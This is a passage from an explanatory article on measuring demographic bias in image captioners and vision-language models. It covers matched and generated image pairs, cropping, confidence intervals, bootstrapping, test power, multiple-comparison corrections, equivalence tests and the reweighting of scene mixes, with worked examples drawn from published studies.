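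Matching has two other limitations. Masking the people hides their gender, age and clothes from the matching algorithm, so it can pair a woman in a suit with a boy in shorts. The scenes in such a pair are similar, but the people differ in more than skin tone. Matching also restricts the comparison to scenes that both groups share. The team kept only 8% of its photographs with a clear skin-tone label, and the discarded photographs include those in which the groups' surroundings differed most.

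### Generating pictures that differ only in the person

Image generators may provide closer pairs than any photo collection contains. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision–Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) present their dataset PAIRS as an extension of the matched pairs from 2021. They used Midjourney to generate a picture of a person in an everyday situation, then applied its variation command until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in nearly the same picture. They did this for 50 situations, producing 200 images, and checked by eye that the remaining differences didn't matter.

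The situations are deliberately ambiguous. Somebody in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and somebody in a ski mask could be a skier or a robber. For a question with two options, Fraser and Kiritchenko consider a model fair if it declines to choose or gives the same answers for all four people. All four open VLMs they tested, which date from 2023, chose the male-dominated occupation significantly more often for men than for women. On social status, three leaned towards rating white people higher, and the difference was significant for two. Direct questions about crime showed no significant difference.

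The results were different for longer texts. The team gave the models six open prompts about the ten crime-related situations, including a request to describe the image in detail. They found a clear bias against Black men or Black women in three situations. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words such as "prisoner" or "criminal" for the Black man, but none did for the white woman. One model, mPLUG-Owl, mentioned guns that weren't there in two pictures of Black people. There were exceptions to this pattern. For example, when the person wore a ski mask, miniGPT-4 called only the white man a criminal.

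These results can't show how often a plain description would go wrong, because the team pooled the descriptions with invented stories and first-person monologues. Each situation also has only one picture per group, so any accidental difference in that picture affects every text about it.

Much larger sets reduce that second problem. The main difficulty for Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, was that changing "Hispanic female" to "Asian male" in a prompt can also change the background. They therefore reused part of the generator's internal layout from one picture to the next. Each set shows one occupation with, for example, six races and two genders. They generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832 after three filters. In a sample of sets that varied race and gender, 97.5% of the pictures matched their descriptions after the last filter, up from 90.8% before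 it.

That last filter kept a set only if CLIP recognised the intended race, gender or body type in enough of its pictures. It probably favours people whose appearance fits CLIP's learned associations with their group, much as majority voting on human labels favours people who look the way annotators expect.

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) collected 57 million responses to these pictures from six VLMs. A classifier rated the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1, and the team took the difference between the highest and lowest ratings within each set. One of the five prompts asked for a description, and another asked for five keywords about the person's characteristics. The table shows the average differences for three of the models.

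| Model | Description, race and gender vary | Keywords, race and gender vary | Description, body type and race vary | Keywords, body type and race vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Descriptions differed much less than keywords for the two open models, presumably because a description can mention only what is visible. The larger values for body type and race are hard to compare with the others because those sets have 30 pictures each, compared with 12 for race and gender, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 30 ratings is larger than of 12 by chance alone.

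A range also doesn't show who gets the worst text. In a separate analysis, pictures of Black men and women accounted for 40% to 50% of the five open models' most extreme responses, although they make up a sixth of each set. With the keyword prompt, GPT-4o refused to answer for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for others. Researchers who score only the answers would miss this difference.

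Generated pictures carry the generator's stereotypes. All five open models used "dreadlocks" unusually often for Black men in these sets. If the generator drew many of them with dreadlocks, the word is accurate and the stereotype is in the picture. "Rapper" and "jail", also on the lists for Black men, are harder to explain that way. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that their own pictures rely on stereotypical cues to race and gender. As a partial check, Howard and colleagues repeated the test with 4,934 photographs of real people from the PATA dataset, and all five open models again produced their most toxic text for Black people. Stereotypes in the generated pictures therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the real photographs were not matched, so differences between scenes may have contributed again.

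### Cropping to the person

The easiest way to separate the two effects is to crop out the scene. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (Girrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2024) crops MIAP and PHASE photographs to the bounding boxes around people and adds portraits from FairFace and PATA. To exclude pictures that reveal an occupation, the paper prompts a large VLM with the question of whether a job is recognisable in the picture and removes every picture for which the probability of "yes" is above 0.25. On a sample of 5,971 images, the VLM's decisions agreed with GPT-4V's 90% of the time.

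The team asked 22 open VLMs the trait, skill and occupation questions that Hirota and colleagues later used on whole photographs. Every model gave significantly different answers for women and men on more than 65% of the personality traits. The models applied "moody", "arrogant", "carpenter" and "mechanician" more often to men, and "nurse" and "secretary" more often to women. Because these gaps run in opposite directions, averaging them would hide most of the bias. The gaps remain when most of the scene is removed, which is evidence that the person affects the output directly.

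Cropping images to the person does not prove that the person alone causes a difference, because a rectangular crop still contains clothes, a strip of background and whatever the person is holding. Girrbach and colleagues give the example of a model that attributes more skills to anyone in a suit. If more men than women in the pictures wear suits, that model will seem to favour men.

Cropping is a bigger problem for captions, because users' photographs include surroundings and much of a good caption describes them. If the counter and the restaurant are cropped out, a model can hardly report that a woman is slicing fish in a restaurant. The reference captions still describe the whole picture, so BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE would penalise the model for omitting details that were cropped out. Hirota and colleagues chose whole photographs because models rarely receive people in isolation. Cropping suits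 questions about a person's appearance, including whether the model gets their gender right, but not comparisons of caption quality.

### When the whole gap is the right one to measure

All of these remedies try to isolate the direct path, but a person who depends on captions is affected by the whole gap. Suppose a blind woman shares photographs with friends who mostly meet in dim, crowded rooms, where a captioning app does badly. Her captions are worse than those of a man whose friends meet outdoors, and it doesn't help her that the app would describe a man in the same room equally badly. To find out whether an app serves two groups of users equally well, its developer should compare the captions each group gets for its own photographs, without adjusting for the scene.

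The whole gap depends on the sample because it includes the effect of the mix of scenes. A gap measured on COCO describes Flickr pictures from more than a decade ago and may not hold for the photographs that blind people take with a phone today. The isolated effect of the person depends less on the sample, but still somewhat, because a model may treat women and men alike in offices and differently in kitchens.

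Adjusting for the scene can also hide part of the harm. If a camera underexposes darker skin and the captions are worse as a result, comparing only equally exposed photographs would make the gap disappear, even though the person's skin colour led to the underexposure. The off-centre position of darker-skinned people in COCO raises a similar problem. If photographers place them there more often, that is arguably part of how they are portrayed, and a model that gives less weight to the edges of an image passes the disadvantage on to the captions. Hirota and colleagues call the removal of informative features "over-adjustment" and count it among the reasons no benchmark can be entirely free of links between gender and scene.

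The isolated effect is instead the right quantity for finding out whether a model treats people differently because of how they look, and what might fix the gap. If the gap comes from dim rooms, training on more pictures of dim rooms should help everyone in them, but if it remains when the rooms are the same, the developer has to change how the model responds to people.

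## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

Developers measure a gap on a limited number of photographs, whether they measure all of it or only the part that comes from the person. Another set of photographs from the same source would give a somewhat different gap, even with the same model. Before trying to explain a gap, it is worth checking whether this variation could have produced it, but most researchers don't. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics.

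### The margin around a gap

Suppose a model gets the gender wrong for 20 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men, with neutral captions counted as correct. The gap, women minus men, is 1 percentage point. Its standard error is the typical amount by which the gap would vary from one sample of photographs to the next. With error rates $p_w$ and $p_m$ on $n_w$ and $n_m$ photographs,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w} + \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}} \qquad\qquad \text{95\% interval} = (p_w - p_m) \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

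Here the standard error is 0.54 points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the gap even though the model made twice as many errors on women as on men. If researchers repeated the test many times on fresh photographs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) say in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly misread a 95% interval as a 95% probability that the true value lies inside that particular interval.

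A gap of the same size can be much stronger evidence of a real difference between groups in a large dataset than in a small one. Idefics3, one of the open models that Xiang and colleagues tested, had a gender error rate 1.69 points higher for women than for men on COCO and 1.68 points higher on Densely Captioned Images (neutral captions again count as correct). COCO had 1,065 photographs per gender, so the gap there is a difference of 18 errors. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large unless the model made more than about 85 errors in total. Densely Captioned Images had only 119 photographs per gender, so the gap is a difference of two errors. Even if the model made no other errors, both would fall on the same gender by chance about half the time.

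The simple formula also breaks down in small samples. PaLI-X, for example, made no errors on the 110 people with the darkest skin tones, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval for a single error rate avoids this. With $\hat p$ for the measured rate and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

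For zero errors in 110, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.4%. In simulations with 100 test items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

### Bootstrapping over photographs

CIDEr gives each caption a score instead of marking it right or wrong. Since a group's CIDEr is an average, researchers can still use the first formula if they replace $p(1-p)$ with the variance of the scores. A group's BLEU is not an average, so it needs another method. The bootstrap, which Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe for comparisons between groups, works for either metric:

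1. Draw photographs of women at random until there are as many as in the original test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Do the same for men.
2. Score both new samples and subtract.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the resulting gaps.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

The photographs in the test stand in for the much larger supply they came from, and redrawing them imitates collecting a new test set.

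Researchers should resample photographs rather than captions. In the *VISBIAS* study, each photograph had 16 descriptions per model, and an odd photograph probably affects all 16. Treating the descriptions as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For the same reason, researchers with matched pairs of photographs should resample whole pairs.

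Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items, and Arawjo warns against it for fewer than 100. The bootstrap only redraws from the existing photographs, so if none of 16 captions has the wrong gender, no redrawn sample will contain an error either, and the interval again has zero width. The bootstrap is therefore useful for BLEU on a thousand photographs, but it can't give a reliable interval for a very small group.

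### How many photographs a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Two groups of people appear in different photographs, so their variances simply add up, and the number of photographs needed per group is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

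The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 2% requires $7.84 \times 0.0295 / 0.0001$, or about 2,300 photographs per group.

Many of the groups in the labelled datasets are smaller than that. The last column below shows the lowest error rate that a test could distinguish from 1% with 80% power if both groups were the size shown.

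| Group | Photographs | Rate distinguishable from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| PHASE validation set, women | 1,617 | 2.2% |
| COCO-gender, darker skin | 1,096 | 2.6% |
| Xiang's COCO test set, each gender | 1,065 | 2.6% |
| PHASE validation set, darker skin | 318 | 4.7% |
| COCO-gender, darker-skinned women | 226 | 5.7% |
| Densely Captioned Images, each gender | 119 | 8.7% |
| PHASE validation set, Middle Eastern | 16 | Roughly 35% |

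Comparisons of women and men can reach 2,300 images per group if researchers use more of the data. COCO-gender has about 3,300 images labelled female, and FACET has about 7,000 photographs of women alone. For skin tone, COCO-gender has less than half of the darker-skin images needed. Its many images of lighter-skinned people only partly make up for that, because a smaller group with the 2% error rate needs about 1,540 images however large the other group is.

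When a small test finds a significant gap, it is also likely to overstate its size. With 119 photographs per gender and true error rates of 1% and 2%, the measured gap must reach about 3 percentage points to be significant, which is three times the true gap.

Combining attributes quickly shrinks the groups being compared. The medical test set in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) had 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. The variance of a group's average is typically proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people in the group, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

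They remedy this by also using data from related groups. For captions, a regression would estimate the error rate for darker-skinned women partly from the rates for darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. A term for the combination of skin tone and gender lets the estimate depart from that prediction if the data are strong enough. On their datasets, this was considerably more accurate for small groups than averaging each group separately. But if a model fails specifically on darker-skinned women and there are few photographs of them, the method will pull the estimate towards the better results of the other groups.

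### Ethnic groups in PHASE

The PHASE results by ethnicity show how much chance can affect scores for small groups. In this retrieval test, Garcia and colleagues had CLIP match photographs to their captions. Recall at 1, 5 or 10 is the share of photographs whose own caption ranked in the top 1, 5 or 10. The Wilson intervals in the last column are not in their paper but can be calculated from its published figures.

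| Group | Photographs | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | 95% interval for recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 16 | 31.3% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 39% to 82% |
| Indian | 90 | 34.4% | 61.1% | 68.9% | 51% to 71% |
| East Asian | 58 | 34.8% | 56.9% | 63.8% | 44% to 69% |
| Black | 194 | 29.4% | 51.5% | 58.8% | 45% to 58% |
| White | 2,231 | 30.6% | 50.6% | 59.5% | 49% to 53% |
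| Latino | 28 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 24% to 58% |
| Southeast Asian | 16 | 31.3% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 18% to 61% |

Recall is 62.5% for Middle Eastern people (10 of 16 photographs) and 37.5% for Southeast Asian people (6 of 16), so what looks like a serious disparity in percentages is a difference of four photographs. Recall at 1 is the same for both groups, at 5 of 16.

Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. CLIP got 16 of the 32 photographs right. If the photographs were split at random into two groups of 16, the number it got right in each group would differ by at least as much as 10 and 6 in about 29% of splits, so the p-value is 0.29.

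The ranking of the groups changes between recall at 1, 5 and 10, as it would with groups of 16 even if every label were perfect. Garcia and colleagues took this change, together with the annotators' low agreement, as a sign that ethnicity labels are highly subjective, which may well be true.

The team's own check supports this. They drew 16 photographs of white people at random, 100 times over, and recall at 5 averaged 50.8% with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. The Middle Eastern result is within one standard deviation of that average, and the Southeast Asian result is just outside it. The same table gives a standard deviation of 0.0 for those two groups, because each has only 16 photographs and drawing 16 without replacement returns the same set every time. This makes the least certain figures in the table look the most certain. The bootstrap would have given a standard deviation of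 about 12 points for each group.

### Seven groups make 21 comparisons

Seven groups form 21 pairs. If no groups differ and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in 21 independent tests is $1 - 0.95^{21}$, or 66%. These tests are not independent, because each group appears in six pairs, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

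The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for testing all 21 pairs of groups. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/21, or 0.0024, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For recall at 5 in PHASE, only one pair, Indian and Latino, has an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, at about 0.04. This is above 0.0024, so no pair differs significantly after correction. A single test across all seven groups gives a p-value of about 0.22.

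In *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use this correction but first reduce the number of tests by comparing each group with everyone outside it, instead of with every other group. Seven ethnic groups then require seven tests instead of 21. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. Choosing the Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian groups because they have the highest and lowest recall is an example of this, so even a p-value of 0.29 understates how easily chance could produce their difference.

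The gap between the best and worst groups is a poor summary for the same reason. Lum and colleagues show that chance inflates it, because the highest score is usually an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. In PHASE, if CLIP's true recall at 5 were 51% for all seven groups, groups of these sizes would still produce an average gap of about 23 points between the highest and lowest scores, close to the measured gap of 25.

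Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups and subtracting what chance contributes. With $Y_k$ for the score of group $k$, $\sigma_k$ for its standard error and $K$ groups,

$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{Var}(Y_1, \dots, Y_K) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

Chance accounts for about two thirds of the variance in recall at 5 in PHASE. In the team's own example, how many high earners an income classifier found seemed to differ clearly between age groups and between racial groups. With a version of this correction adapted to the bootstrap, the intervals for those differences included zero.

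### Training runs and photographs

An interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Zhao and colleagues calculated theirs over five training runs. Oscar's CIDEr score was 3.0 ± 1.1 points higher for images of lighter-skinned people than for images of darker-skinned people, and another training run would probably produce a similar gap on the same images. The interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only about 1,100 images of darker-skinned people. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biology data, calculates its intervals over test items to include this kind of uncertainty.

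The choice of images alone gives the gap a margin of error of roughly 5 points if the CIDEr scores of single captions have a standard deviation of 80, which is plausible for scores that average around 100. This estimate is based on 1,096 images of darker-skinned people and about nine times as many of lighter-skinned people. The interval for Oscar's gap would then run from about −2 to 8, and adding the variation between training runs would barely widen it. None of the six captioners' gaps would be significant. Anyone with the captions could replace the assumed 80 with the real figure, or bootstrap over the images.

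Similar gaps across the four captioners are only weak evidence that the gap is larger than chance, because all four described the same photographs. If a few dozen of the darker-skinned people happened to be in scenes that are hard to caption, all four captioners would score lower for that group.

Flamingo's developers did the reverse, using a test on individual captions that accounts for the choice of images but not the training. This is how a 9.1-point gap could fail to reach significance when gaps of 2 to 3 points had seemed clear a year earlier. The 2021 gaps also lie well within Flamingo's margin of error of about 16 points. The two studies therefore conflict much less than they appear to from their verdicts alone.

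### When "no significant gap" means "no meaningful gap"

A test with few photographs will usually find no significant difference, even if the model treats groups differently. With 1,065 photographs per gender, a test would miss a true difference between error rates of 1% and 2% about half the time. Zhao and colleagues caution that their experiments may have missed bias where they found none.

To claim that two groups get equally good captions, researchers need an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, they state a margin, the largest gap that they would consider harmless. They then calculate a 90% interval for the gap, using 1.645 in place of 1.96. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, they can reject the possibility of a larger gap, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one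 for each direction.)

Phi-3.5-vision, which Xiang and colleagues also tested, shows the difference this makes. It made the same number of gender errors for men and women on Densely Captioned Images, and one more for women on COCO. Suppose its error rate was about 1% on both datasets and the stated margin was 1 percentage point.

| Test set | Photographs per gender | Gap, women minus men | 90% interval | Within 1 point? |
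|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densely Captioned Images | 119 | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.1 | No |
| COCO | 1,065 | 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.8 | Yes |

The gap of exactly zero is the weaker evidence of equality, and Flamingo's skin-tone gap with 32 examples in the prompt is weaker still. The 90% interval for Flamingo's gap (darker minus lighter) runs from about −16 to 11 CIDEr points, so the result would support a claim of equality only if a gap of 16 points were considered harmless.

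Showing that a gap is small takes more photographs than finding one. If the true error rate is 2% for both groups and the margin is 1 point, a test needs about 3,400 photographs per group to have 80% power. The margin cannot be calculated, because it depends on a judgement about harm. A 1-point margin on gender errors allows up to one extra misgendered person per hundred captions, and the people described may not agree that this is harmless.

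## Explaining why datasets disagree

A model may misgender women more often in one dataset and men more often in another. It may respond differently to the people in the two sets of photographs, but chance, a different scoring rule or a different mix of scenes could also reverse the gap. In 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported several of these reversals in recent models, with enough detail to work out how many photographs each reversal depends on.

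### Reversals that rest on one photograph

The team ran six open VLMs on four datasets. COCO-gender and Densely Captioned Images (DCI) tested captions, VISOGENDER tested the choice between "his" and "her", and VisualCoT tested answers to questions about photographs. Every test set had equal or nearly equal numbers of women and men. For captions, each model got the same instruction to describe the image in one sentence and always chose the most probable next word.

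The error gap in the table is the gender error rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative gap means a higher error rate for women. Neutral captions count as correct. The paper reports only percentages, but multiplying them by the number of photographs gives the number of errors.

| Model, without examples | Gap on COCO-gender | Errors: men, women (of 1,065 each) | Gap on DCI | Errors: men, women (of 119 each) |
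|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | 1, 11 | +0.84 | 4, 3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | 5, 6 | +0.84 | 2, 1 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | 1, 19 | −1.68 | 0, 2 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 0, 1 | 0.00 | 1, 1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | 2, 2 | −0.84 | 0, 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.19 | 3, 1 | −0.84 | 0, 1 |

The measured bias of Qwen-VL, MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-VL reverses direction between the two datasets. Xiang and colleagues conclude that researchers who judge a model by a single dataset risk overgeneralising.

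The error counts make these reversals much less convincing. One photograph changes the result by 0.84 points on DCI, and each of the three reversals depends on a net difference of one photograph there. Qwen-VL's gap on COCO-gender is a difference of ten photographs, and chance would split its 12 errors that unevenly less than 1% of the time. On DCI, it made four errors on men and three on women, so one different caption could have removed the gap. The gaps for MiniCPM-o and Qwen3-VL have no clear direction on either dataset.

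Four models have a nonzero gap on both datasets, and for three of them the gap reverses direction between datasets. If the direction on DCI were a coin toss for each model, at least three of the four gaps would reverse about 31% of the time. The advice to use more than one dataset is still good, but these reversals are weak evidence for it.

### A difference that holds on both datasets

One difference between women and men in the same experiment does not reverse. The table shows reveal rates without examples for five of the models.

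| Model | COCO-gender: men | COCO-gender: women | DCI: men | DCI: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.4% | 93.5% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Idefics3 | 65.0% | 81.6% | 18.5% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 22.9% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 49.0% | 60.4% | 16.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.5% | 82.7% | 36.1% | 59.7% |

Four of the five models mention gender more often for women on both datasets, and the fifth, Phi-3.5-vision, mentions it more often for men on both. The sixth model, Qwen-VL, also mentions it more often for women on both when the prompt includes two random examples. Even on DCI, the difference for Idefics3 and Qwen3-VL is far larger than chance would produce.

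Reveal rates probably agree better across datasets than error rates because they are based on far more captions. In DCI, Idefics3 used a gender word for 54 of the 119 women and 22 of the 119 men, whereas its error gap comes from two captions. The consistent direction of the reveal gap does not explain why the models use gender words more often for women. Women may be closer to the camera in both datasets, for example, which would make their gender easier to recognise.

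### Much larger gaps in a pronoun test

On VISOGENDER, some of the gaps are enormous.

| Model, without examples | Gap, one person in the photograph | Gap, two people in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | +13.04 | +35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | +2.90 | +3.64 |

In the photographs with two people, MiniCPM-o preferred "his" for 60 of the 130 women whose job the sentence named, and "her" for only one of the 126 men. Phi-3.5-vision made more errors on men (53) than on women (eight), and both models' gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

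Phi-3.5-vision made one gender error in 2,130 COCO captions, but it used a gender word in only about 450 of them, presumably those where the person's gender was easiest to recognise. In the pronoun test, the model cannot leave gender out, and in photographs with two people it must also work out which person the pronoun refers to. A 36-point gap in pronouns and a near-zero gap in captions can therefore both be correct for the same model.

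All six models lean in the same direction in both halves of VISOGENDER. This could be a stable bias about people at work or a preference for one pronoun in this particular sentence. MiniCPM-o's results favour the second explanation. With two randomly chosen examples in the prompt, its gap on photographs with two people went from −45.36 to +37.12, while its overall error rate barely changed, from 23.8% to 22.4%. The examples mainly changed which pronoun it chose when it was wrong.

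### Examples in the prompt shift the gap

Xiang and colleagues also varied the gender of the people in the example images. They put two, four, six or eight captioned images in the prompt and repeated each test with five random draws. The table shows the average gap with eight examples, either all of men or all of women.

| Model | COCO: men in examples | COCO: women in examples | DCI: men in examples | DCI: women in examples | Pronouns, two people: men in examples | Pronouns, two people: women in examples |
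|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −1.84 | −0.30 | −2.52 | +2.86 | −85.38 | +9.04 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.32 | −0.15 | 0.00 | +1.18 | −37.23 | +51.81 |
| Idefics3 | −2.38 | −0.62 | −2.18 | −1.01 | −50.88 | +32.28 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −1.88 | +2.14 | −5.55 | +9.08 | −30.48 | +66.54 |
| InternVL3.5 | −1.13 | +0.06 | −1.34 | +0.50 | −57.42 | +54.80 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.30 | +0.19 | +0.34 | 0.00 | −63.98 | +41.66 |

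Five of the six models have a lower gap on both caption datasets when the examples show men than when they show women. The caption gaps of the sixth, Qwen3-VL, hardly change. In the pronoun test, all six models have a negative gap with examples of men and a positive gap with examples of women.

Giving a model example captions of only one gender mainly makes it misgender the other more often. Without examples, Phi-3.5-vision misgendered 0.8% of men and 0.8% of women on DCI. After eight examples of women, it misgendered 10.6% of men and 1.5% of women. After eight examples of men, it misgendered 1.9% of men and 7.4% of women. Part of the increase comes from the model using gender words more often. Every example caption contained a gender word, and the model's reveal rate on DCI rose from 16% to about 87%.

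Quality scores barely changed despite the shift. On COCO, Phi-3.5-vision scored 35.8 on BLEU-4 when given eight examples of men and 36.4 when given eight of women. Its CLIPScores were 32.0 and 31.7, respectively.

The gender of the examples did not affect question answering either. Xiang and colleagues tested three models on questions about 1,056 men and 1,056 women, after replacing words such as "man" in the questions with neutral ones. The gap between men and women differed by at most 1.8 points across ways of choosing the examples. The researchers infer that such examples affect gender bias only when the answer itself contains gendered language. This fits the results on all four datasets.

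A small gap between groups can be misleading when a model fails on nearly everything, because the groups' error rates can't differ by much. In that test, MiniCPM-o had a gap of only −0.31 when prompted to reason before answering without examples of people, but its error rate was 99% for both women and men. With two random examples, the error rate fell to 42%, so the earlier failures probably had more to do with the format of the answer than with the photographs.

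Choosing examples that resemble the test photograph did not reliably help. The pool of COCO examples had 538 men and 267 women, so this method picked men too often. With eight examples chosen this way, the gap for Phi-3.5-vision was −2.25 when the method compared images and −2.35 when it compared captions. Both were slightly worse than the gap with examples of men only. A pool with equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps to −1.50 and −1.31.

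The team also replaced the example photographs with synthetic images generated from the same captions. Most models then used fewer gender words, which automatically lowers the error rate if neutral captions count as correct. Among captions with a gender word, the gap still shrank in most comparisons, but usually by less than 0.4 points, or about four photographs per gender.

### How a mix of scenes can reverse a gap

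Larger test sets would settle whether a reversal is due to chance, but they would not remove differences between scenes. Suppose a model correctly captions 95% of portraits and 80% of distant sports shots, for both women and men. Its overall accuracy would still differ between the two groups if one appeared in a larger share of portraits.

| Group | Portraits | Distant sports shots | Correct captions overall |
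|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% |
| Men | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86% |

In the first dataset, the gap in caption quality, women minus men, is 6 points. In a second dataset, where 80% of the men's images and 40% of the women's are portraits, the same model has a gap of −6 points. Collecting more photographs of each kind would make both figures more precise, but they would still disagree.

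Reweighting removes a gap of this sort by giving both groups the same mix of scenes. If $p_g(b)$ is the share of group $g$'s photographs with scene type $b$, and $q(b)$ is the share in the chosen common mix, each photograph gets the weight

$$w_g(b) = \frac{q(b)}{p_g(b)}$$

Reweighting both groups to a common mix of 60% portraits and 40% sports shots gives each portrait of a woman a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each sports shot of a woman a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. For men, the weights are 1.5 and about 0.67. Both groups then average 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%, and the gap is zero in both datasets.

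The differences in PHASE are about half as large as those in this example. Garcia and colleagues had workers label what each person was doing, and the labels differ sharply by gender.

| Activity in PHASE | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Posing | 42.8% | 21.0% |
| Sports | 5.1% | 26.9% |
| Everything else | 52.1% | 52.1% |

If the hypothetical model got 95% of the posing photographs and 80% of the sports photographs right, women would come out 3.3 points ahead in PHASE. This assumes that the remaining photographs show the same mix of activities for women and men, and that the model does equally well on both groups in them. That gap is as large as many of the measured gaps in caption quality, even though the person's gender did not affect the quality of any caption.

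No one has published caption scores for PHASE by activity, so the effect of posing and sports is unknown and could also favour men. In Garcia and colleagues' retrieval test, CLIP did slightly better on men than on women. If posed photographs are easy to describe but have captions that would fit many other pictures, the same mix of activities could raise women's scores in a captioning test and lower them in a retrieval test.

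Framing can have a similar effect on comparisons by skin tone. In PHASE, lighter-skinned people take up more of the picture on average than darker-skinned people. If a model describes large figures better, it will seem to describe lighter-skinned people better.

The mix of scenes in a dataset can reverse the gap between groups even when the model does treat them differently. Suppose a model scores 2 points higher on women than on men in portraits, but 5 points lower on women in sports shots. If portraits make up 80% of each group's images and sports shots the rest, the model scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points higher on women overall. If portraits make up 40%, it scores 2.2 points lower on women. Matching women with men by scene type within each dataset would not remove this disagreement, because both groups already have the same mix. Researchers have to reweight both datasets to a common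 mix, and the gaps for each scene type are more informative than the average.

Reweighting also costs precision, because a few photographs end up counting a lot. A common estimate of the effective number of photographs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of photograph $i$. In the first invented dataset, 100 photographs of women are worth only 80 after reweighting. The loss is much greater when one group hardly appears in a scene, and if a group never appears in it, no weight can fill the gap.

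### Gaps that vary from object to object

Objects can have the same effect as scene types. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023), tested how well CLIP, the object detector Detic and the pixel-labelling program LSeg recognised objects in photographs of women and of men. (A different Hall led the team that built VISOGENDER.) They used 25,215 photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed object labels, and 408 kinds of object that each appeared in at least 50 photographs per gender.

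For each object, the team calculated average precision, which is high if a program ranks photographs with the object above those without it. All three programs did better on neckties in photographs of men. For many other objects too, all three did better on photographs of the same gender. The differences between women and men largely disappeared when averaged over all 408 objects. The team reports similar findings on COCO.

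Even if a captioning program's gap between groups stays the same for each object, its average gap can change direction from one dataset to another because the mix of objects changes. For example, a dataset full of office photographs would give more weight to neckties than one full of beach photographs.

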